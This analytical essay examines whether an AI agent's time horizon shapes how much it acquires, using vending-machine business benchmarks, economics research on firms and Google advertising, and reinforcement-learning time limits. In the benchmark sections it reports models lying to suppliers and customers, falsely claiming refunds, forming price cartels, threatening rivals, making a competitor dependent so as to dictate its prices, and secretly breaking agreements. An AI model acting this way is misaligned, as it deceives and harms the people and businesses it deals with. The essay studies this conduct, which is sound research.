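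*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests models as the finance chief of a company over 132 simulated months. The company must never run out of cash, and its value at the end determines the score. Each month the agent can update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Money it raises takes one to six months to arrive, so a request in the last few months may come too late to help. Fundraising is a direct measure of acquisition here. If agents respond to the horizon, they should make fewer requests near the end, or in a shorter run, when the company's finances are the same.

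Comparing only the outcomes of long and short runs would be misleading, because a company has more time to fail in a longer run. Han and colleagues found that the company survived all 132 months in 16% of runs. If the risk of failure had been constant, it would have been about 1.4% a month, and about 85% of runs would have survived the first year. Far more of the 132-month runs than 12-month runs would therefore end in failure, even if the agents made the same decisions each month.

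A fair comparison would look at decisions made over the same stretch of time. In CEO-Bench, that means adding up what the agent spent on advertising, development and research in the first 50 days of a 500-day run, and comparing it with the total for a full 50-day run. The simulator suits this comparison well because it uses separate random number generators for its different parts. With the same seed, for instance, an agent that keeps paying for market research discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever it does elsewhere in the business. Differences in early spending would then be easier to attribute to the horizon, provided the experimenter ran each version often enough to average out the models' own inconsistency.

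## Why do agents with the same one-year profit goal differ?

Agents with the same one-year profit goal probably differ because training has given them different dispositions and levels of skill, though the tests behind this conclusion are small. Vending-Bench 2 and its competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, give every model the same simulated year and the same kind of business. Some models tried to control a rival's supplies or prices, and others did not. If the horizon alone decided how much an agent acquires, all the models skilled enough to see this opportunity should have tried to do so.

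### The two simulations

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business on its own for a year. It negotiates with suppliers by email, manages stock and sets prices. Epoch AI notes that some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers ask for refunds. The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. The published score is the average balance over five runs.

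In the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reproduces the agents' instructions from Andon Labs, the company behind both simulations. Andon Labs tells each agent to earn more than its competitors and warns that only the top earners will stay in business after the year ends, while the rest face shutdown.

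The next table covers only the single-player test. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the other two come from the news article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*.

| Model | Final balance, single-player |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787.43 |
| Claude Fable 5, at its best setting | $5,680.26 |
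| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478.16 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and all of these models earned less than 13% of that. They could probably have earned most of the difference through ordinary trading, such as finding cheap suppliers and keeping the machine full.

It is harder to tell which test produced Claude Opus 5's average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes it to a year of competition between models. But it also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won while paying far more in refunds, so the figure may come from the single-player test.

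### Which models sought leverage?

Andon Labs tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview in the Arena against two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, this version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models did this. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs, and Andon Labs had no access to the final version. Anthropic expects the final version to behave at least modestly better, because it did somewhat better on prosocial behaviour in other tests.

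Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that it found no case of Claude Opus 4.8 showing the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than those models.

Opus 4.8 also threatened rivals who cut their prices. In one message, it warned that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would run out of money first in a price war. Andon Labs classes this as price fixing, but a large cash reserve can give an agent leverage just as control of supplies can. The finding about Opus 4.8 is therefore narrower than it appears, because although the model did not make a rival dependent on it, it did try to use its financial strength to set a rival's prices.

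Claude Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one case where the model planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer and dictate its prices. Fable 5 wrote that it saw a chance to profit while creating a relationship "where I control the supply chain". In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was also the only model to propose fixing prices.

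Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in six Arena runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, relays a TechCrunch report that Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to. The model offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing.

GPT-5.5's results suggest that a model could win without such tactics. It finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena and ahead of Opus 4.8 in an earlier contest, and it never accepted an invitation to fix prices. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) summarises a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which said that GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.7 using clean tactics. Altman had an interest in publicising this, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

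### Did the leverage cost anything?

Supplying a rival may involve no sacrifice, and then it isn't an acquisition. If an agent buys cans at $0.60 and sells them to a competitor at $0.90, it earns $0.30 on each can immediately and gains leverage without giving anything up. Even an agent looking only a month ahead would have reason to do this. Fable 5 mentioned profit and control together in its remark, which fits this case.

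Wholesaling involves a sacrifice if the rival uses the stock to take the agent's own customers. Suppose the rival buys 500 cans a month, which earns the agent $150, but the agent loses 150 retail sales worth $1.20 each, or $180. The agent is then $30 a month worse off. If it waits three months for the rival to become dependent and then forces it to raise its prices, the agent will have lost $90. If it gains $60 a month from then on, it breaks even four and a half months after it started. This plan would pay off within a one-year episode but not within a three-month one.

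Opus 5's conditional discounts lie between these two cases. Each discount lowers the wholesale margin immediately, but the agent can benefit from the rival's higher retail price within days, so it needs little patience to make the offer.

It is therefore unclear whether any of these models accepted early losses for the sake of later profit. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview includes no prices or dates, so it doesn't show whether the model lost money before making its threat. Dates would also help test whether the horizon matters. If it does, models should spend money on making others depend on them early in the year, but they could gain leverage that costs nothing at any time.

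### Lies, refunds and broken agreements

Much of the misconduct in these tests made or saved money immediately, so it is weak evidence about the models' horizons. Fable 5 lied to a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, which could reduce the cost of its next order. Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not. The earlier version of Mythos Preview knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed it for.

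Refusing refunds can be a sign of a short horizon. If unhappy customers stop buying, the agent saves money now but loses later sales, and it loses more of them the longer it has left to trade. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in total over its six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing effort because there was no clear penalty. If Opus 5 owed customers as much as GPT-5.6 Sol paid, it saved about $108 a run, or roughly 1% of a balance of $11,182.

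Price agreements also pay quickly. After one such agreement, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, so it could earn more from the next sale onwards. Keeping an agreement may require patience, as in the earlier example of two companies setting prices. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. All three had the same year to trade, so the length of the run doesn't explain the difference. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, during which both rivals undercut it.

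The number of agreements counted also depends on what the agents put in writing. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* describes a case in which Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An observer who read only the emails would have counted this as a refusal.

### The effect of rewarding relative profit

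The Arena prompt sets a different goal from the single-player test, because an agent can succeed by making its rivals poorer. Suppose cutting off a rival that buys from it wholesale costs the agent $200 in income and the rival $500. The agent's balance falls by $200, but its lead over that rival grows by $300.

This can remove the need for a long horizon. In the earlier example of squeezing out a competitor, the agent lost 30 in each of four periods and broke even only after 16 periods. If the rival loses 40 in each of those four, the agent's lead grows by 10 a period from the start. An agent that cared only about the next period would attack, even if it never recovered its own losses. Aggression in the Arena is therefore weak evidence that a one-year horizon leads agents to invest in leverage.

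The incentive is less simple when three models compete, because weakening one rival doesn't improve the agent's position against the other, which may gain customers without spending anything. Forcing one rival to raise its prices could likewise help the other rival as well as the agent.

The threat of shutdown may give an agent a reason to win that extends beyond the year. Suppose a tactic costs an agent $300 in expected profit but raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The tactic is worthwhile if continuing to operate is worth more than $1,500 to the agent. The final balance doesn't include that value, so an agent that took the threat seriously would have a longer horizon than the year it is scored on. It isn't clear that any model did. In the passage that Andon Labs quotes about the wholesale customer, Fable 5 mentioned profit and control of supply but not survival.

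Mythos Preview threatened a rival's supply and Opus 4.6 did not, although both received the same instructions in the same contest, so the prompt alone cannot explain the difference. The two models may have responded differently to those instructions, though. Rerunning the contest without the sentence about shutdown, and then with each agent scored only on its own balance, would show how much of the aggression depends on the wording.

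### Skill and opportunity

Some models may have lacked the means to gain leverage. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. If Opus 4.7 can buy a can for $0.50 and Opus 4.8 pays $1, Opus 4.8 can't resell it to Opus 4.7 at a profit. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Opus 4.8's restraint with supplies could therefore be due to its weak business.

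Opus 4.8 may also have planned less far ahead, even though it had a full year. At the "Max" reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at "High" and had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often to make room. It earned much more at "High", and Andon Labs hypothesizes that this was because it could remember things for longer. Its many overlapping notes included some called "endgame_plan", so it hadn't forgotten the deadline altogether.

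Skill at running the business doesn't explain why it was Fable 5 that planned to make a rival dependent. Its best single-player balance was $107 (less than 2%) below that of Opus 4.8, and it also finished behind Opus 4.8 in the Arena. General ability might still matter, because thinking of a way to control a competitor may take different skills from keeping a vending machine profitable. Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as the most capable model it had trained.

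Fable 5 also had more chances to propose deals, because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. The share of those emails that were attempts to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's, which implies at least about twelve times as many coordination emails. The difference in email volume contributes more to this gap than the greater tendency to collude in each message. But Fable 5 may have written to its rivals more often in order to influence them, so the volume may not be purely a matter of opportunity.

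The opponents also differed. Mythos Preview faced Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A rival that overpays its suppliers is an obvious customer for a wholesaler, so Opus 4.8's weaknesses might have made Fable 5's plan more attractive. An experimenter could separate the models' tendencies from their opportunities by testing each model against the same opponents, with the same suppliers and stock.

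### Few runs in a known simulation

Five or six runs are too few to show that a model never seeks leverage. A model that seeks it in a third of its runs would have about a 13% chance of not seeking it in any of five. Even 12 runs can give ambiguous results. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models had the same underlying tendency, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The evidence on wholesale dependence is even weaker because it comes mostly from single incidents.

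The models may also have behaved differently because they knew the business was simulated, which seems to have made Fable 5 bolder and Opus 4.8 sometimes more cautious. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the simulation might contain, and it turned down one price agreement as risky and probably against the rules.

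The reporting system may have encouraged the bolder response. In the Opus 5 contests, agents could complain to management about unfair conduct, but they always received the same automated reply and no one intervened. An agent that noticed this would have had little reason to expect anyone to stop it.

TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't accept that misconduct is harmless if a model knows it is in a simulation. He argues that people can separate a video game from real life, but no one has established that models can separate a benchmark from a real business. Even if he is right about the risk, a model's awareness that it is in a simulation makes the results harder to interpret as evidence about time horizons. A model that treats the contest as a game may consider cornering a rival a fair move, regardless of what it would do with a real company's money.

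### What training may have changed

Differences between models from the same company suggest that something in their training matters. Opus 4.8 largely lacked the tactics that Andon Labs had seen in Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 showed some of them again less than two weeks after Andon Labs published its findings on Opus 4.8. The simulated year stayed the same length. Andon Labs believes that models learn to misbehave when their training environments reward it, and that they then justify their conduct to themselves. The vending results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because the experiments don't vary the training.

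The models' reasons for restraint also differed. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected collusion because it valued ethics and integrity above short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, Andon Labs judged that it was mostly afraid of the consequences. The break-even rule applies to an agent that fears a penalty, because it will weigh the penalty against the expected gain. A longer horizon could then make leverage worth the risk. It would not change the decision of an agent that refused on principle, so the same increase in horizon could have a large effect on one model and none on another.

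A model's disposition may also depend on the situation. Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models and a better overall score for misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. A few days later, Andon Labs reported that Opus 5 had invented supplier quotes and broken truces. Both findings could be accurate, because a model might be honest with its users but ruthless towards competitors when competing for profit. A general safety score would then be a poor guide to how acquisitive a model will be when it runs a business.

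The tests give every model the same one-year goal, but a defender of the horizon thesis could argue that the thesis concerns the reward used in training. The models could have learned in training to look different distances ahead. Anthropic's general descriptions of how it trained Mythos Preview and Fable 5 don't rule this out, because they mention post-training and fine-tuning but not episode lengths or discount factors. To explain the results this way, the defender would need evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 on shorter reward windows than those two models. Without that evidence, the tests count against the idea that a stated one-year goal is enough to determine how much an agent acquires, but they leave open how much the horizon of the training reward matters.

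## Do firms and advertising systems acquire more when they look further ahead?

Firms that can wait longer for profits seem to spend more on customers and equipment, although economists can rarely separate the effect of a firm's time horizon from that of its finances. Companies are a useful comparison because they earn real money and, unlike the models in the vending tests, differ in how long they can wait for it. In Google's research on advertising, however, looking further ahead led the company to show its users fewer advertisements.

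### Low prices as an investment

A shop usually charges new and regular customers the same price. Lowering that price attracts newcomers who may stay for years, but it earns the shop less from regulars, who may find it expensive or inconvenient to go elsewhere. The paper *Coordination and Lock-In* explains that these switching costs give a seller market power over its existing customers. Firms compete for that power in advance with introductory offers and price wars.

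Suppose a shop cuts its price by 4 for one period and attracts five new customers like the one in the earlier sections, who brings in 12 a period and stays with probability 0.95. The regulars would have bought anyway, so the shop gives up 4 on each of them.

| Regular customers | Cost of the price cut | Shortest window in which it pays | Lowest γ at which it pays, with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
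| 100 | 400 | 8 periods | 0.909 |
| 200 | 800 | 22 periods | 0.976 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 35 periods | 0.990 |
| 300 | 1,200 | None | None below 1 |

Cutting the price acquires customers, and a longer horizon favours it. But a shop with more regulars needs a longer horizon for the cut to be worthwhile, because it gives the discount to more people who would have paid the high price. With 300 regulars, it should charge the high price whatever its horizon. In this example, the horizon determines how large the customer base grows before the shop switches to the high price.

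### Firms that need cash now

A firm that is short of cash may have to put this month's income ahead of next year's. *Capital-Market Imperfections and Countercyclical Markups* (Chevalier and Scharfstein, 1996) presents a model in which such firms raise prices during recessions to increase their short-run profit, which reduces their investment in market share. The paper also reports supporting evidence from the supermarket industry.

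The same trade-off appears in the price-cut example. Suppose the shop needs cash, so that a dollar today is worth $1.50 to it in later income. With 100 regulars, the cut effectively costs $600 instead of $400, and it pays off only if the window lasts at least 14 periods instead of 8. The shop behaves as if it had become less patient, although it cares about the future as much as before.

Heavy debt can have a similar effect. Chevalier (1995), in *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition*, studied supermarket chains that were bought largely with borrowed money, in what are called leveraged buyouts. When a chain announced a buyout, the market value of its local rivals tended to rise, which suggests investors expected weaker competition. Other chains were also more likely to enter or expand in a local market where a large share of the existing firms had gone through buyouts. How much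 a firm acquires may therefore depend on its rivals' horizons as well as its own.

The financial crisis of 2008 provides evidence from a wider range of industries. In *Inflation Dynamics During the Financial Crisis*, Gilchrist, Schoenle and colleagues (2016) matched the prices of individual goods to the balance sheets of the firms that produced them, using data on about 600 producers from January 2005 to December 2012. In 2008, firms that were short of cash raised their prices, while firms with enough cash lowered theirs. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the stronger firms took market share from the weaker ones.

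Weak firms may also have differed from strong ones in other ways, such as how fast their costs were rising. But Gilchrist and colleagues report in an earlier draft that the difference in pricing appeared mainly in sectors where a firm's current price probably affects how many customers it keeps. The investment explanation predicts this pattern, because a low price today gains a firm nothing later if its customers choose afresh each time they buy.

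These studies support the weak form of the horizon thesis. They compare profit-seeking firms that differ in how urgently they need profit. They also show that harvesting isn't proof of a short horizon, since a firm with long-term plans may raise prices for a year just to survive. An agent that fails when its simulated company runs out of money could have the same reason to harvest, even with a long reward window.

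### Listed and private companies

Another approach is to compare companies listed on a stock market with similar private ones. Economists have worried since at least the 1980s that managers of listed companies favour quick results. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) tested this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, using a new source of data on private American firms. It covered around 300,000 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

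Asker and colleagues found that listed firms invested substantially less than private firms with similar observable characteristics, and responded less when investment opportunities changed. The researchers had to assume that private firms with only a few owners face less short-term pressure. Firms also choose whether to list, and a company may do so when its fastest growth is over. It would then invest less for reasons unrelated to how far ahead its managers look.

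Even if the stock market does cause the difference, it's hard to tell whether it does so by changing the horizon or the metric. A share price should reflect all the profit that investors expect a company to earn, so it works like a terminal value. A manager who leaves next year but owns shares would still have a reason to invest in projects that take ten years to pay off. But if investors can see this quarter's earnings and can't judge the investments, the manager can raise the share price by cutting spending, much as an agent can exploit a terminal value that measures its assets badly.

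### Low interest rates and market leaders

Lower interest rates, like a higher γ, give the future more weight. Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) argue in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* that when rates are low, market leaders invest more than their followers to stay ahead.

Their simplest example has two firms on a technological ladder. When the firms are level, each earns 0.5 a period. A firm one step ahead earns 1, and its rival earns nothing. A firm two steps ahead still earns 1, but its lead is permanent. Either firm can spend η²/2 a period to advance at an average rate of η steps a period. The second step brings the leader no extra income and only removes the rival's chance of catching up, so it resembles leverage more than an ordinary asset.

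Liu, Mian and Sufi prove that as the interest rate falls, the leader's investment rises by more than the follower's. Solving their equations for five interest rates gives these results for a leader one step ahead.

| Interest rate per period | Equivalent γ | Leader's rate of advance | Follower's rate of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
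| 0.1 | 0.90 | 3.75 | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 7.59 | 3.84 |

An impatient leader invests less than its follower because it already has all the available income, but a very patient leader invests about twice as much as its follower. Catching up would only bring the follower level with the leader, and patient firms that are level spend heavily to get ahead. The follower therefore has less to gain from investing, and the leader invests partly to avoid that contest.

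In the full model, where a lead can be any number of steps, a very low interest rate eventually reduces total investment. Leaders get so far ahead that followers have little hope of catching up, and then neither has much reason to invest. In the version fitted to American data, productivity growth is highest at a real interest rate of about 4% and falls below that rate. A longer horizon can therefore reduce an industry's total investment even while it strengthens the leader's incentive to protect its position.

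A tax on the leader's profits does little to change this. Liu, Mian and Sufi found that as the interest rate approached the growth rate, growth fell to the same level with a 10% tax as without one, because a permanent lead remained extremely valuable. Letting followers copy the leader's technology faster did raise growth. These results all depend on followers catching up gradually. If a follower could overtake the leader in a single step, a lower interest rate would always increase total investment.

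The American data provide little evidence on whether the mechanism is real. Liu, Mian and Sufi chose four parameters to match four figures: productivity growth and the profit share of revenue, each in 1984–2000 and 2001–2016. A close match is a weak test when there are as many parameters as targets, and other theories could explain the same trends. Liu, Mian and Sufi also made errors in calculating how the economy moves from high to low interest rates. They reported that a fall from 4% to 2% would boost productivity growth for less than three months. In a comment on the paper, Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido (2023) corrected the time scale and restored some omitted terms, and found a boom of about 20 years. Leaders also pulled ahead much more slowly in the corrected version, but the main theoretical results still hold.

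In *Falling Rates and Rising Superstars*, Kroen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how industry leaders, the top 5% of listed firms by market value, and other listed firms responded to 247 scheduled announcements by the US central bank between 1994 and 2024. They measured how far each announcement surprised the markets within a 30-minute window. When rates were already near zero, an unexpected cut of 0.1 percentage points caused the leaders to expand their property, plant and equipment by 7% more than the other firms. The leaders' borrowing and purchases of other companies also rose more. The difference shrank at higher interest rates, and Kroen and colleagues estimate that it would disappear at a rate between 3% and 5%.

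Liu, Mian and Sufi's theory predicts this pattern, but cheaper credit could also explain it. When interest rates were near zero, the same small cut reduced leaders' borrowing costs by 0.27 percentage points more than followers'. Kroen and colleagues do not try to establish which mechanism is responsible, and the size of the effect doesn't show which one it is either. Cutting the discount rate from 1% to 0.9% raises the value of $1 due in ten years by only about 1%, but it raises the value of an income that lasts forever by 11%. Discounting alone could therefore produce a large response only in firms that expect to stay ahead for a very long time.

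In a preliminary paper, *Monetary Policy, Industry Leaders and Growth*, Garg and Weber (2025) find that leaders also gain when interest rates rise. In data on 86 American industries from 1991 to 2023, a standard index of market concentration was about 5% higher ten quarters after a rate rise of one percentage point. Rate cuts had no significant effect. Garg and Weber attribute the gain to leaders' steadier profits, which lead investors to demand a smaller increase in returns from them when credit tightens. They consider this compatible with the mechanism Liu, Mian and Sufi propose, since leaders could gain from both rises and cuts for different reasons.

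An interest rate changes both how much firms value the future and how much they pay to borrow, whereas a discount factor in an agent's reward changes only how much the agent values the future. The studies of interest rates are therefore a weaker guide to trained agents than their large samples suggest. The theoretical model may be more relevant because it gives both firms the same cost of capital.

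### Fewer advertisements at Google

Online advertising is a more direct case, because a company can change how far ahead it measures results without changing its finances. Websites usually choose between two designs with an A/B test, which shows each design to a random group of users and compares the results over a few days or weeks. The design with more advertisements often wins. But users who see many poor advertisements may learn to ignore them, and the test may end before this reduces income.

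Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured this learning at Google. They showed two groups different advertisements, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier. Running an A/B test for longer wasn't enough, because seasonal changes and updates to other systems could hide the small effect.

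They also tracked users' learning as it happened. Each day they drew a fresh random group from users who normally saw the standard advertisements, and showed them the new design for that day only. They measured the effect of long exposure by comparing this group with users who had seen the new design for weeks. Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), a conference paper on the same research, the direction of this change depended on the quality of the advertisements users had previously seen or clicked.

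As a result, Google reduced the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. The conference paper makes a slightly more cautious claim about advertising in general, that showing fewer advertisements should have a neutral or even positive effect on business.

A simple example shows why a short test could lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose halving the advertisements immediately cuts a website's revenue by 30%. Users' willingness to click on the remaining advertisements then rises towards a level 60% higher, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each month.

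| Months counted | Revenue after the cut, compared with no cut |
|---|---|
| 1 | −30% |
| 3 | −22% |
| 12 | −4% |
| 18 | +1% |
| No limit | +12% |

Monthly revenue passes its old level in the seventh month, but the site needs 18 months to recover what it lost in the first six. With no end date, the cut increases total discounted revenue if the monthly γ is above about 0.926. If users became at most 40% more willing to click, monthly revenue would never return to its old level, and the cut would lose money over any horizon.

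At Google, Hohnhold and colleagues built models that predict the long-run effect of a change from measures available early, such as the quality of an advertisement, so Google did not have to wait years to judge it. They used the predictions to define what the advertising system should optimise. This lengthened the horizon by changing the metric, so we can't tell from this case whether the longer horizon or the new metric mattered more.

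Each long study supplied only one data point, so the models were fitted to very little data, and the effects of changes to the page's layout were much harder to predict. The business results come from Google employees, whose summary gives no revenue figures, and their method leaves out how advertisers react. Still, the experiments measured users' learning directly, and Google acted on the result in one of its main products.

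Three months is short compared with how long people use a website. Facebook's testing system withholds the changes it tests from a holdout group of users to measure their combined effect over a longer period. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used this group for a nine-year experiment on the effects of advertising.

### Goodwill or leverage?

Showing fewer advertisements fits the definition of an acquisition because Google gave up revenue at first to gain users' attention later. It also made the service less annoying. A longer horizon can therefore make a system both more acquisitive and less exploitative. Measuring only the growth of the customer base would not show that the system had become less exploitative.

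A patient seller tends to build goodwill when customers notice how it treats them and can easily respond. Google's users, for example, could ignore poor advertisements, and the company's income fell when they did. When customers cannot leave or respond, treating them well earns the seller little, and a patient seller has more reason to look for ways to keep them dependent.

Suppose changing suppliers would cost a customer 60, and the customer will need the product for 12 more months. After signing the customer up, a seller can charge up to 5 a month more than its rivals before switching becomes worthwhile. To win this customer, a seller with a three-month window would offer an introductory discount of up to 15, while one with a 12-month window would offer up to 60. The more patient seller appears more generous at first, but it plans to recover the discount once the customer is dependent.

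The customer doesn't necessarily lose from this. If several sellers compete for the contract, they may have to offer the full 60, which covers all the later overcharging. *Coordination and Lock-In* notes that the initial competition to win customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. The customer is worse off if only one seller can afford the discount, or if the customer doesn't foresee the higher prices.

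The same action can also build both goodwill with customers and leverage over rivals. The firms that cut prices in 2008 benefited their customers while taking market share from weaker competitors. A firm engaged in predatory pricing also charges low prices at first, so an observer who sees only the early prices can't tell which kind of firm it is. The difference appears later, when customers have no other supplier or a rival tries to return.

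A firm's reason to invest also depends on its market position. In the price-cut example, a shop with many regulars has less reason to invest because a discount costs it more. In Liu, Mian and Sufi's model, a patient leader has more reason to invest than its follower because it could lose its lead. The shop invests to gain extra customers, while the leader invests to protect the income it already has. A long horizon may therefore lead a growing business to shift from acquiring customers to acquiring leverage, especially if its rivals can catch up only slowly.

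### From firms to trained agents

The arithmetic behind these choices applies to any agent that maximises profit, whether it is a company or a trained model. The studies of supermarkets and of the 2008 crisis suggest that real decisions roughly follow it, at least in direction. The sizes of the effects are unlikely to carry over to trained models, because people run companies, and they have careers, legal duties and scruples that a reward for profit doesn't include.

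Companies also have no fixed end date. A firm that overcharges its customers in December still has to deal with them in January, even if its managers have already received their bonuses. An agent whose episode ends in December never deals with its customers again, so it has more reason to exploit them than a firm with an annual profit target does.

An agent could learn about delayed effects more easily than Google did, because it can repeat the same simulated year thousands of times. But it can learn only about effects that the simulator includes. Customers in CEO-Bench dislike advertisements, which gives a patient agent a reason to limit advertising. If a simulator's customers never tired of advertisements, even a very patient agent would learn to show as many as possible, and it might do the same with real customers.

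## Can an agent trained on short episodes still acquire for the long run?

An agent trained on short episodes can still acquire for the long run, because an episode's length only sets how long the agent trains before a reset. Results after the reset can still affect the reward or how the agent learns from it. Suppose an agent runs a business in episodes of three periods and can acquire the usual customer, who costs 100, brings in 12 a period and stays each period with probability 0.95. The customer brings in an average of 34.2 before the reset. An agent that counts only this income should refuse, but several common training arrangements would lead it to acquire the customer anyway.

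### Value estimates that continue past the time limit

Many reinforcement learning methods use a value estimate V, a prediction of the total discounted reward the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. After each step, the trainer moves the prediction towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ × V(next situation)

Researchers call this bootstrapping because it uses one prediction to correct another. If the company has gone bankrupt, no reward can follow and the second term is zero. If the episode has only run out of time, the trainer can keep the second term, as though the business would carry on. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls this partial-episode bootstrapping.

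The agent can then learn a customer's long-run value even though no episode lasts longer than three periods. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the predicted value of a customer starts at zero. The first update raises it to 11.9, the discounted value of one payment. The second adds the chance of another payment and raises it to 23.1. After 12 updates it exceeds 100, so the agent should buy. It eventually settles at 199.7, the customer's value when there is no end date.

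Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. When they instead treated the time limit as a real end and told the agent how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, because this gained some distance and the fall that followed no longer mattered. A business agent does much the same when it extracts as much profit as it can from its customers in the last period.

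An agent can also act as if an episode will continue past its time limit when its trainer never intended this. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent without this information always set off for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it. It had visited the same squares with different amounts of time left, and its value estimates averaged these cases. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left could likewise keep spending to acquire customers in the final period.

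Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and they recommend starting episodes from varied situations. If every three-period episode begins with an empty company, the agent never sees a large customer base and can only guess what one is worth. Bootstrapping is also unavailable under GRPO, which scores whole attempts and uses no value estimate.

Outsiders may not know whether a trainer has used bootstrapping past the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports similar improvements from this method in other simulated walking tasks, and adds that researchers often overlook the setting or leave it undocumented. Outsiders therefore can't work out an agent's horizon from the published episode length alone.

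### Rewards built from predictions

A trainer can also reward the agent now for the long-term results that a model predicts. According to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), many companies already invest in estimating long-term effects from short-term data, as Google did with its advertisements.

One widely used method is the surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues developed. An analyst uses records of past customers to fit a formula that predicts eventual spending from early behaviour. The analyst then applies the formula to the early behaviour of customers in a new experiment, and compares the average prediction for those who received a treatment, such as a discount, with the average for those who did not.

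*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. Among customers with the same known characteristics, chance alone must decide who gets the treatment. The early measurements must capture every way the treatment affects the final outcome. And the link between early behaviour and final outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment.

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used the index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In their first experiment, the newspaper cut the price for 806 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The discount cost the newspaper about $15.50 for each subscriber who would have paid full price anyway. The researchers predicted three-year revenue from six months of payments and reading habits. The resulting rule would have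 given the discount to 21% of subscribers, with a predicted gain of $40 per subscriber over three years (95% confidence interval $10 to $75).

After 18 months, Yang and colleagues compared a rule based on actual 18-month revenue with one based on revenue predicted from six months of data. The two performed about equally well, and the rule based on predictions did better than one based on short-term proxies. Six months of data can therefore support decisions with a much longer horizon. If a trainer rewarded an agent with predicted three-year revenue as soon as it retained a subscriber, a one-week episode could have a three-year horizon.

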